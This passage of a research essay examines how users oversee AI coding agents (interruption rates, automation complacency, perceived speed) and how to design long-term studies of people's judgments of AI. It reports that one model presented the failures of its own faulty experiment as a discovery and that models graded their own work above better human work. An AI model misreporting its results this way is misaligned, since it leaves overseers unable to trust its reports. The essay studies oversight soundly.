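If 40% have automatic approval, the interruption rate is 9%. The 21% and 1% are hypothetical, and Anthropic reports automatic approval by session, not by turn. But the calculation shows that interruptions can rise from 5% to 9% without anyone becoming more watchful, if users move to a mode in which interrupting is the main way to object.

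Many interruptions also have nothing to do with errors. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32%. They interrupted in another 17% because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% because they already had enough help. If the 32% also applied to experienced users, they would be supplying context or corrections in about 3% of turns.

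From August to December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic staff intervened per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This suggests that the agent needed less help, but the staff were also gaining experience, and Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded.

### The share of errors people catch

To decide between less checking and better-aimed checking, we would need to know what share of the agent's errors people catch. Let $e$ be the share of turns with a serious error, $c$ the share of those errors that make the user interrupt, and $f$ the share of turns that the user interrupts for any other reason. Then

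$$\text{interruption rate} = ec + f, \qquad \text{missed errors} = e(1-c)$$

The invented numbers in the table show how two experienced users with the same interruption rate could differ. Both face more errors than the new user because they give the agent harder work.

| User | Turns with an error ($e$) | Errors caught ($c$) | Other interruptions ($f$) | Interruption rate | Turns with a missed error |
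|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 5% | 80% | 1% | 5% | 1% |
| Experienced, checks better | 8% | 100% | 1% | 9% | 0% |
| Experienced, checks worse | 16% | 50% | 1% | 9% | 8% |

Anthropic measured how often users interrupted the agent, but not how many errors there were to catch. The company says experienced users may interrupt more because they take on more challenging tasks. The interruption rate also excludes errors that people catch by refusing an action or by testing the result after the agent stops. A full count would require finding the errors users missed, for example by planting known errors or having specialists recheck a sample of accepted work.

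The agent can also stop to ask for help. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it asked more often than people interrupted it. These questions help only when the agent recognises that it is unsure, not when it is confidently following a wrong plan. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

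### Why a reliable machine gets less attention

Aviation research is a reason to take the less favourable reading seriously. *Automation complacency* is the tendency to monitor a machine less closely than its performance justifies, usually because it has worked well so far. In a 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people steer and manage fuel in a simplified flight simulator while an automated system watched the engine gauges. The system sometimes missed a fault, which people then had to spot themselves. They caught far fewer of these faults when the system's reliability stayed constant than when it alternated between high and low. They monitored the gauges well when that was their only task.

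People often do other work while an agent runs, which is part of the appeal. Like the people in the simulator, a programmer who starts a twenty-minute task and turns to email is dividing their attention between their own work and a machine that is usually right. Experience may not solve this, since a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not overcome it.

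Checking less can still be sensible as an agent improves. Suppose a check takes $t$ minutes and would find a serious error if there were one. Let $p$ be the chance of such an error and $C$ the number of minutes it would cost if nobody caught it. The check is worthwhile when

$$pC > t$$

A five-minute check is worthwhile if $p$ is above about 4% when an error would waste two hours, or above about 0.2% when it would waste a 40-hour week. Someone could therefore reasonably approve small edits automatically but inspect every change to a live website. It would be complacent to stop inspecting the website changes too because checks of small edits had rarely found anything.

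Anyone who looks at the simulator's gauges can see a fault, but a person can study code written by Claude Code carefully and still miss what is wrong with it. Programmers can, however, run the software to see whether it works. Anthropic notes that this makes software unusually easy to supervise, and that experienced users may change their habits more slowly in fields where checking a result takes as much skill as producing it.

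### Knowledge of the task

Someone may have had hundreds of sessions with an agent and still know little about the current task. In the study of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic examined expertise in the task by having Claude read each transcript and rate the person from novice to expert. By this definition, a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust is a beginner. An accountant who has never used Python can be an expert if they know exactly which rules a Python script must enforce and notice the unusual case that it gets wrong.

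The difference between novices and everyone else was large:

| Outcome | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Abandoned after trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

Some sessions ran into trouble, meaning that the transcript contained evidence of failure, such as an error message, a failed test or a frustrated user. The share of these sessions that ended in verified success rose from 4% for novices to 15% for experts. Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, subject, month and estimated value, from people in the same broad occupation group, so experts are unlikely to have done better only because their tasks were easier.

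These results fit the idea that knowledge helps people choose what to check, but the way expertise was rated weakens the evidence. Claude rated expertise partly by what people asked it to verify and whether they corrected it or it corrected them. People who visibly caught errors were therefore more likely to be rated as experts, so the ratings can't serve as independent evidence that experts catch more errors.

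A session counted as a verified success only if Claude judged that the person had achieved their goal and there was firm evidence, such as passing tests, saved code that matched the work, or the user's explicit confirmation. A session can still count as a success if the program contains a mistake that neither the user nor the tests detect. Anthropic says it could not measure real-world outcomes, including whether anyone went on to use the code.

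Experts also had more to check. A typical message from an expert led to 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with 5 actions and about 600 words for a novice. At 240 words a minute, the expert would need about 13 minutes to read the output and the novice two and a half. If experts spend only a little longer reviewing, they inspect a smaller share of the agent's work, though they may choose the right parts to check.

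The study provides less evidence about how people change with use. Its roughly 400,000 sessions came from about 235,000 people, an average of 1.7 each, so it mostly compares different people and can't follow many of them as they learn.

### Why feeling faster is poor feedback

People who cannot easily measure an agent's errors may judge it by how much time it seems to save. A 2025 trial by METR showed that this impression can be unreliable. Sixteen experienced open-source programmers completed 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools. Tasks took about two hours on average, so a typical participant spent roughly 15 hours on tasks with AI allowed.

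Before the trial, the programmers expected AI to reduce the time they needed for tasks by 24%. After many hours of using it, they still believed it had reduced that time by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI.

The programmers in the trial that found a slowdown mainly used models from early 2025. METR began a new experiment that August with newer tools. Programmers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

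METR considers these later estimates unreliable, and probably too low. Some programmers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and others held back tasks for the same reason. It was also hard to measure the time spent on one task when a person ran several agents at once. METR thinks AI probably sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year before. Programmers who felt faster by then may really have been faster, but the first trial shows that people can feel faster while working more slowly.

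One reason is that people normally do each task only once, so someone who used an agent has to imagine how long the task would have taken without it. They may also mistake reduced effort for reduced time, because waiting for an agent is less tiring than writing code.

Some of the work an agent creates also comes later. Suppose an agent takes four minutes to write a program that would have taken an hour by hand. The next day, its user spends 70 minutes finding out why the program gives wrong totals. The user may remember the task as taking four minutes and the 70 minutes as a separate problem, although using the agent took 14 minutes longer overall than doing it by hand.

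The feeling of speed can mislead someone deciding how much to check. Skipping a review immediately makes the work feel faster, whether or not the result contains an error. A person who goes by that feeling is rewarded each time they check less, and may not find out when they miss an error. More sessions do not necessarily give people the information they need to correct a wrong impression, as with the students who never learned the correct answers to their reasoning questions.

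### What close review finds

Some faults are found only when someone who knows the work examines it closely. METR found that maintainers of open-source projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written solutions they reviewed, all of which had passed the automatic tests in a well-known programming benchmark. The solutions came from agents of mid-2024 to late 2025, so the share may be lower now. But the result is a reason for caution about any measure of success that relies heavily on passing tests, as Anthropic's verified success does.

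Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has done a similar review of current models using its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the first round, held in October, in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and research project design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt without human help.

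Epoch's researchers then graded the results against the requirements they would set for a colleague. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with an average of 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) still consider this a failure in *We tried to automate Epoch*, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those pieces if a person had submitted it.

The record of an agent's work can show faults that aren't visible in the result. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their text limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Someone who read only the conclusion could have found it interesting and plausible, but checking the settings would have shown that the experiment was faulty. Astra was also unlikely to stop and ask for help, because it had treated the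 problem as a discovery.

The November round included newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two scored about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 on that index. Someone choosing between the two models by index score would have had no reason to expect a 17-point difference on this work.

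Hong's review also found that in the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. A hurried reader could easily miss these weaknesses, because a report can be fluent and accurate in every sentence but still leave out its most important result. The models did better at some other work, and two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

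Epoch's standard is demanding and partly reflects its house style. For example, reviewers criticised one of Fable 5.1's graphs as cluttered, but another organisation might have accepted it. The task selection also made the October results look somewhat worse, because Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do acceptably in one try. The models had only one attempt at each task, whereas ordinary users can ask for corrections. The grading is therefore better evidence that close review finds faults than of how often a typical user would receive unusable work.

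Close review takes time, so a busy user might want to leave it to a model. Hong's results suggest that this is also a problem, because the models ranked their own output above better work by people. An agent asked to grade its own report may give a good grade to work that a specialist would send back.

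## What studies of long use can show, and how to design them

Anthropic's logs cover hundreds of sessions for some Claude Code users, but researchers can't tell from them whether experience made those users more careful. Laboratory experiments can show what caused a change, but they usually last an hour or less. No design combines long, natural use with firm evidence about causes, so researchers have to decide which matters more for their question and then keep as much of the other as they can.

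### What each design can establish

In a *single-session experiment*, researchers decide what people see, for how long and in what order. If they randomly assign people to different systems, they can attribute a difference between the groups at the end to the systems. They could also randomly assign different session lengths, up to an hour or so, but most give everyone the same limit. Researchers can't tell from one session whether an effect would last until the next day.

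A *randomised trial over days or weeks* can show whether a difference between two systems grows, shrinks or persists. It can show the effect of repeated contact only if the researchers randomise how much contact people have. Kirk and colleagues, Akbulut and colleagues, and Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to a kind of chatbot, but not to more or fewer sessions. Fang and colleagues found that loneliness fell slightly over four weeks, but they note that holidays or the season could explain this, because the trial had no group without a chatbot. They also first measured emotional dependence after a week of use, so their baseline included any dependence that formed in that week.

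Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, randomly assigned 1,400 US adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a challenging one, a neutral one or none. People with a chatbot had 12 sessions of 7 to 20 turns each, while the others only filled in surveys at the beginning and end. Comparing people who had a chatbot with those who didn't can show the combined effect of the 12 sessions, but it can't separate the effect of the chatbot's replies from that of putting one's thoughts into words 12 times. Adding a group that kept a written diary could help separate the two.

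In a *diary study*, people record their experiences as they use a product, and in a *panel study*, researchers survey the same people several times. Both can show how a person's judgment changes in ordinary use. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) surveyed students before use, after their first use and after extended use. Students were more likely to report increased trust after the first use and decreased trust after extended use (p = .03). The p-value is approximate because the test treats the two sets of answers as coming from different students. A single survey after the first use would have missed the later decline. But without a comparison group, it is hard to tell whether the students lost trust because they saw more errors or because their work became harder.

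*Usage logs* record what very large numbers of people did, sometimes over years, but not what they thought. The users also chose how much to use the product. *Who Benefits from AI?* (Riedl and Bogert, 2024) showed how misleading this self-selection can be by following 52,000 players on the chess site Lichess for more than five years. Players can ask an AI to review a finished game and show them better moves. Most never did this in their first 50 games, while one did it 49 times.

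Chess players who used an AI program's reviews seemed to improve, but the gain disappeared once Riedl and Bogert accounted for more motivated players choosing to use the reviews. The study measured skill at chess rather than judgments of AI, but the heaviest users of a chatbot may likewise have differed from other people from the start.

Logs can support causal claims when something outside users' control changes. Riedl and Bogert used 42 major updates to the site as natural experiments and found that AI feedback made players' strategies more alike. Outside researchers can rarely attempt this with chatbots because, as *Long-term Measurements* notes, private companies hold most of the data.

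The designs also differ from ordinary use, and from one another, in the conditions under which people form their judgments:

| Design | Motive | Stakes | Feedback on accuracy | Memory between sessions | Freedom to leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-session experiment | Pay or course credit | Usually a small bonus | Researchers decide | None needed | Leaving may cost the payment |
| Trial over days or weeks | Pay, often with a bonus for finishing | Usually low, though personal problems may be real | Researchers decide, or none | Researchers switch it on or off | Leaving costs later payments |
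| Diary or panel study | Own reasons, plus any pay for surveys | Real | Whatever ordinary life provides | Whatever the product has | People can stop using the product, the surveys or both |
| Usage logs | Own reasons | Real | Often invisible to the researcher | Whatever the product has | Complete, but the log may not show why someone left |

Paying participants to return can change a trial's results. Someone who finds a chatbot irritating may return 19 times for pay but never without it. The trial can then record how irritated people's ratings change as they keep using the chatbot, which the logs of a commercial product would rarely show.

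### People who leave

Suppose 100 people start using an assistant. Half of them rate their trust in it at 60 on a 100-point scale and half at 40, so the average is 50. Over the next three months, everyone in the distrustful half stops using it. A survey of current users now finds an average of 60, which looks like a ten-point rise in trust. But if we follow the same people, the rise disappears:

| People surveyed | Average at the start | Average after three months |
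|---|---|---|
| Everyone using the assistant at the time | 50 | 60 |
| The 50 who stayed | 60 | 60 |
| The 50 who left | 40 | Unknown |

The average among current users could rise while everyone's trust falls. If average trust among the 50 users who stayed had dropped from 60 to 55, the survey average would still have risen from 50 to 55.

Following the same people corrects the false rise, but the table still lacks ratings from those who left. If they would now rate their trust at 20, the average for everyone who started has fallen to 40. The best remedy is to keep asking them. Researchers can ask for a last rating when people leave and pay them to complete the final survey whether or not they still use the system. If some people still don't answer, researchers can report the range of possible results. In this example, the missing ratings could be anywhere from 0 to 100, so the true average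 could be between 30 and 80.

A randomised trial can also be biased if more people drop out of one group than another. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, 15.7% of the people with a chatbot dropped out, compared with 10% of those without one. The researchers report no significant difference in dropout across conditions (p = .36), but their test statistic and p-value fit a comparison of three groups, presumably the three chatbots. If all four groups were the same size, a gap this large between people with and without a chatbot would be unlikely to arise by chance (p of about .01). The gap is easy to explain, since people with a chatbot had to complete 12 sessions and those without one only two surveys, but it makes the comparison with no chatbot less reliable than the comparisons between chatbots.

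The dropout rate depends on where the count begins. Akbulut and colleagues report a rate just under 10%, counting from the end of the first session. Before that session, 1,381 people had completed an eligibility survey, and the researchers excluded 82 of them for skipping a great many questions or giving nearly uniform answers. Of the 1,299 who remained, 999 finished all five sessions, a loss of 23%. Losing people before they meet their chatbot doesn't bias the comparison between chatbots, but it narrows the population to which the results apply. For example, people who skip personal questions may also be slow to confide in an AI.

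### Length that people choose

Self-chosen length can make extra time look harmful when it helps. Imagine a Turing test in which half the games are easy and half are hard. In both kinds, another ten minutes raises the interrogator's accuracy by ten points:

| Type of game | Accuracy after 5 minutes | Accuracy after 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 90% |
| Hard | 50% | 60% |

If interrogators choose to stop after 5 minutes in easy games and 15 in hard ones, accuracy might be 80% in the short games and 60% in the long ones, so extra time would seem to lower accuracy by 20 points. If the researcher instead assigns the time limits at random, half the games under each limit are easy and half are hard. Accuracy in this example would then be 65% after 5 minutes and 75% after 15, showing that extra time raises accuracy by 10 points.

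Many interrogators would probably still leave a 45-minute game early if they could, since those in the untimed games in New Zealand took 14 minutes on average. Making everyone stay would measure the effect of 45 minutes of contact, including any boredom, while letting people leave would measure the effect of a 45-minute limit, which may be closer to ordinary life. Either way, the analysis should compare people by the limit they received, because sorting them by the time they used brings back the original problem.

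Random time limits are impractical when people use a product for months in their own way. Researchers can instead ask for judgments at random times. People who choose when to write in a diary study will tend to record the sessions that annoyed or impressed them, but if researchers message them at random times, they will also report on dull ones. Researchers can likewise ask each interrogator for a provisional verdict at a randomly chosen minute of a conversation. The verdicts will show how accuracy changes over time, regardless of when people would have chosen to stop.

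### Updates, repeated questions and required use

Over several months, a company may update its model several times, and users' opinions may change because the product did. The simplest remedy is to keep the same version throughout the study. Kirk and colleagues could do this because they used an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run, but it was far smaller than the leading models. A researcher who uses a company's model over the internet has less control, as Jones and Bergen found when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 between their shorter and longer games.

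If researchers cannot freeze the product, they can have a second group start later. Suppose users rate their trust in an assistant at 50 in week 1 and 62 in week 12, after an update. New users who start in week 12 rate it at 58. Since these users have no experience of the product, eight of the 12 points probably come from the update or from a change in public opinion about AI, and only the other four can come from experience. It is best to recruit both groups at the same time and decide at random who waits, because people who sign up three months later may differ in other ways. A waiting group would also have helped Fang and colleagues separate the effect of the chatbot from that of the season.

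Asking people about something can change what they think about it. In the week-long texting study by Gressel and colleagues, a nightly question about whether a partner might be an AI would have given volunteers the idea that the researchers were trying to withhold. Researchers can measure this effect by varying how often they ask. If 40% of people suspect an AI after a week of daily questions, but only 15% of people first asked on the last day do, the repeated questioning accounts for about 25 percentage points. Researchers can also ask each person only once, on a randomly chosen day, and compare answers across days to see how suspicion develops over the week, though this takes many more participants.

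Infrequent questions also make it hard to tell when a judgment formed. Kirk and colleagues asked every Friday whether people saw the chatbot more as a tool or as a friend. Over the month, people placed the warm versions 14 points closer to "friend" than the cold ones, with no significant change from week to week. This view must have formed by the end of the first week, but weekly questions can't show whether it took one conversation or five.

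Paid participants return because they have to, so their attendance is weak evidence that they want to. Researchers can find out whether they do by also recording voluntary use. Kirk and colleagues did this on a small scale with the optional goodbye at the end of their study. A trial could go further by requiring ten minutes a day, allowing more, and leaving the chatbot available for an unpaid week after the last survey. Ibrahim and colleagues capped sessions at 20 turns, which kept exposure similar but hid how long people would have continued. Voluntary use is a result of people's experience, so researchers can compare it between randomly assigned groups but should not treat it as an assigned condition.

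### A Turing test with random time limits

A single experiment could settle much of the uncertainty about whether longer conversations help people tell a machine from a human. Researchers would use the same model and persona prompt throughout. Each interrogator would talk to the machine and a human witness at the same time, with a randomly assigned limit of 5, 15 or 45 minutes. Researchers would recruit all three groups during the same weeks and from the same places. At the end, they would ask every interrogator which witness was human, how sure they were, and why.

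The limits differ by a factor of three, so a natural analysis asks how much the win rate changes each time the limit triples. Let $p$ be the machine's win rate, and let $x$ be 0 for 5 minutes, 1 for 15 and 2 for 45. The researchers would fit

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x$$

and test whether $\beta_1$ differs from zero. A fall from 60% to 50% between the shortest and longest games corresponds to a $\beta_1$ of about −0.2. They should publish this plan before they collect any data. Otherwise they could try several ways of analysing length and report the one that worked.

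*Power* is the chance of getting a statistically significant result if the effect is real. For 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of games in each group is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the win rates in the two groups. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With win rates of 60% and 50%, this gives

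$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.24 + 0.25)}{0.01} \approx 384$$

A slightly more exact formula gives 388, so researchers should plan for about 390 games per group, or 1,170 in all. Detecting a drop half as large, from 60% to 55%, would take about 1,530 games per group.

Existing comparisons are much smaller. Jones and Bergen's closest like-for-like comparison had only about 145 games at each length. With so few games, a real fall from 60% to 50% would produce a statistically significant result only about 40% of the time, even if every game came from a different person.

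The 15-minute group contributes very little to the estimate of $\beta_1$, which depends mainly on the two extremes. Its purpose is to show the shape of the change:

| Pattern | 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 45 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady fall | 60% | 55% | 50% |
| Early fall, then level | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Late fall | 60% | 60% | 50% |

A 15-minute test is long enough if the fall comes early, but even 45 minutes may be too short if it comes late. Early, late and steady falls all produce nearly the same $\beta_1$, and a study with 390 games per group would often fail to tell them apart. Distinguishing an early or late fall from a steady one with 80% power would take nearly 1,200 games per group.

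A trend test can also miss a rise followed by a fall, like the one Bouleimen and colleagues may have seen with their Reddit discussions. The plan should therefore separately compare the middle group with the other two.

**Repeated games.** Researchers could save on recruitment by having each interrogator play several games, but those games count for less. Someone who knows a revealing question will probably use it every time, so their fourth verdict partly repeats what their first one showed. If each person plays $m$ games and the correlation between two verdicts by the same person is $\rho$, the games are worth only

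$$\frac{\text{number of games}}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With four games each and a correlation of 0.1, 390 games are worth 300. The researchers would need about 507 games per group to make up for this, though they could get them from 127 people instead of 390. Human witnesses who play repeatedly cause the same problem, because one who writes stiffly may lose every game.

Repeated games can be more useful if each person plays at all three lengths in random order. Researchers can then compare each interrogator's results across lengths, which largely removes the effect of differences in skill between people. But people may learn from a 45-minute game and do better in the 5-minute game that follows, so the researchers would have to check whether the order affected the results.

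The 1,170 games would take about 420 hours to play. Each game needs an interrogator and a human witness, so the researchers would pay for about 845 hours of people's time. At the £12 an hour that Kirk and colleagues paid, that comes to roughly £10,000. The 45-minute games account for nearly 70% of the cost, which helps to explain why researchers prefer short games.

People are also more likely to abandon a long game. If 10% of the 45-minute games ended without a verdict and the machine won half of the rest, its win rate across all the games could be anywhere from 45% to 55%, depending on the missing verdicts. That range is as wide as the effect researchers are looking for, so they should ask for a verdict from anyone who leaves.

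### Conversations with a machine-written history

Wu, Wu and Zhao (2024), in *X-TURING*, found a way to test long conversations that takes less of people's time. They gave a model 100 turns of a real person's chat messages to imitate. The model then wrote 100 more turns alone, playing both that person and a friend, with ten turns on each of ten topics. A real person joined only after this and chatted with the model for ten turns.

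The judges were outsiders, 236 volunteers in total. They compared the last ten turns with a conversation between two humans on the same topic and decided which one involved a machine. The *pass rate* is the share of these judgments that were wrong, so guessing would produce 50%. Wu and colleagues also tested conversations of 3 and 10 turns without the machine-written history:

| Model | 3 turns | 10 turns | 110 turns |
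|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 51.9% | 38.9% | 13.3% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 51.8% | 32.1% | 7.1% |
| Qwen-110B | 46.5% | 22.7% | 1.1% |

(The paper gives 44.6% for Qwen-110B at 3 turns, but this is lower than both of the figures it averages. The table shows their average weighted by the number of topics.)

The two drops in each row have different explanations. Between 3 and 10 turns, the judges get more text to read. They see ten turns in both the 10-turn and 110-turn conversations, so the second drop shows that the models wrote less like humans after a long history. Qwen-110B became wordier and used too many emojis. When the models could send only one message at a time, Claude 3 Sonnet's messages were 2 words longer than the real person's in the 3-turn conversations and 17 words longer after 110 turns.

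This is good evidence that a long history can change a model's behaviour, but the size of the change may be specific to the method. The model wrote both sides of the conversation, and each finished block became part of the text it imitated in the next, so a small oddity could grow with each block. A real friend would have kept adding human messages, which might have kept the model's style stable.

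The method leaves out the person's own experience of the conversation. People who joined for the last ten turns had not taken part in the first hundred, so they could not catch the model contradicting what it had said the day before. They also had no time to grow fond of it or get used to its manner. In real use, these effects could help or hinder detection, since people may excuse the mistakes they notice, as they did in the week of texting.

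The machine-written turns also didn't take place over real time. *Long-term Measurements* gives an example of why this matters. Someone who mentions depressive thoughts ten times in one conversation may only be curious about the topic, but someone who mentions them once a week for ten weeks may be in more serious trouble. Both cases can contain the same number of turns, so a test that matches only the turns can't show how the person or the model responds to the passing weeks.

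The pass rates also come from only 25 topics. Many judges read each conversation, but one odd conversation would have misled or helped everyone who judged it, so their verdicts are not independent. The models are old, and newer ones may keep a consistent style for longer.

Replacing the judges as well would have hidden most of the effect. With GPT-4 as the judge, GPT-4's pass rate fell only from 44% (11 of 25 conversations) at 10 turns to 36% (9 of 25) at 110.

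### Simulated users

Researchers can save more money by replacing the person with a simulated user, as in the tests of sycophancy and therapy conversations. Simulated users can produce thousands of long conversations overnight, and no one is harmed if a chatbot encourages a delusion. The more closely the simulated users resemble people, the more researchers can learn from these conversations.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 451 people with 31 simulated users. Both played customers dealing with the same AI agent on 165 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight. A 100-point index measured how closely the simulated users matched people's behaviour, task outcomes and ratings. The best simulated user scored 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. More capable models were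 not reliably better at playing the customer.

The agent succeeded more often with simulated users than with people because the simulated users were too easy to serve. They tended to give all their details at the start, showed little confusion, and tried something else without objecting when the agent made a mistake. People were more likely to object. The models also overrated the agent. GPT-5.1's ratings were too high by 55% of the rating scale for human-likeness and by 18% for overall quality. The human customers were paid to play a role, so people who actually need to change a flight might differ even more from the simulated users.

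*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) avoided that weakness by using about 1,000 real chatbot conversations in which a user worked on one task for at least four turns. Simulated users then attempted the same tasks. Real users wrote 150 words per conversation on average, while general-purpose models playing users wrote between 309 and 2,102. The models also gave more positive feedback and revealed more about themselves.

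Some simulated users also stopped sooner than real ones. Real conversations averaged 7.0 turns, while those in which one version of Google's Gemma 3 simulated the user averaged 4.3. This is a particular problem for research on length, because a test that stops after four turns misses any failure that would have appeared in the seventh.

A fixed correction can't solve these problems, because the errors vary with the difficulty of the task and the group being simulated. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulated users made an agent look worse than it was on hard tasks and better than it was on moderately difficult ones. They were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

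Simulated users are easier to justify when the aim is to rank systems. According to *MirrorBench* (2026), *SimulatorArena* (2025) found that simulated users with detailed profiles ranked assistants much as people did in multi-turn conversations for maths tutoring and document writing. A ranking can be right even if every score is too high. If people give three assistants 70, 60 and 50 points and simulated users give them 85, 78 and 70, the order is the same.

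But a study of length measures change over time, and the errors in simulated users' ratings may not stay constant over that time. A simulated user does not get bored, reconsider advice overnight or miss a chatbot at the weekend unless its instructions cover this, and then its behavior follows the researcher's guess about what people do. If ratings from simulated users stay level for 50 turns, we learn almost nothing about whether people's ratings would. *Long-term Measurements* adds that most current simulations cover only a few sessions, that longer ones can drift into unrealistic situations, and that simulated users can't reveal risks that are absent from their training data.

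Simulated users are therefore most useful for finding model failures that appear late in a conversation. If thousands of simulated conversations suggest that a chatbot begins to contradict itself around turn 30, researchers still need a study with people to learn whether users notice the contradictions, and that study needs to run past turn 30.

### What to report about length

The first session of a study is rarely a person's first contact with AI. Nearly half of Fang and colleagues' participants already used ChatGPT by text at least a few times a week, and a third of Kirk and colleagues' had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year. Any study of how people judge an AI system, even one with a single short session, should report:

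- the time and the number of turns people actually had, with the median and range as well as the limit, and the number of sessions and days they covered;
- who decided when to stop, and what people lost by leaving early;
- how many people started and finished, where the count began, and the last ratings of those who left;
- the exact model version and the dates of use, any updates, and what the system remembered between sessions;
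- when and how often people answered questions, and whether they ever learned if the system had been right;
- how much people had used AI before the study;
- the length in the same sentence as the main result, as in "interrogators chose the machine in 60% of games with a median length of four minutes".
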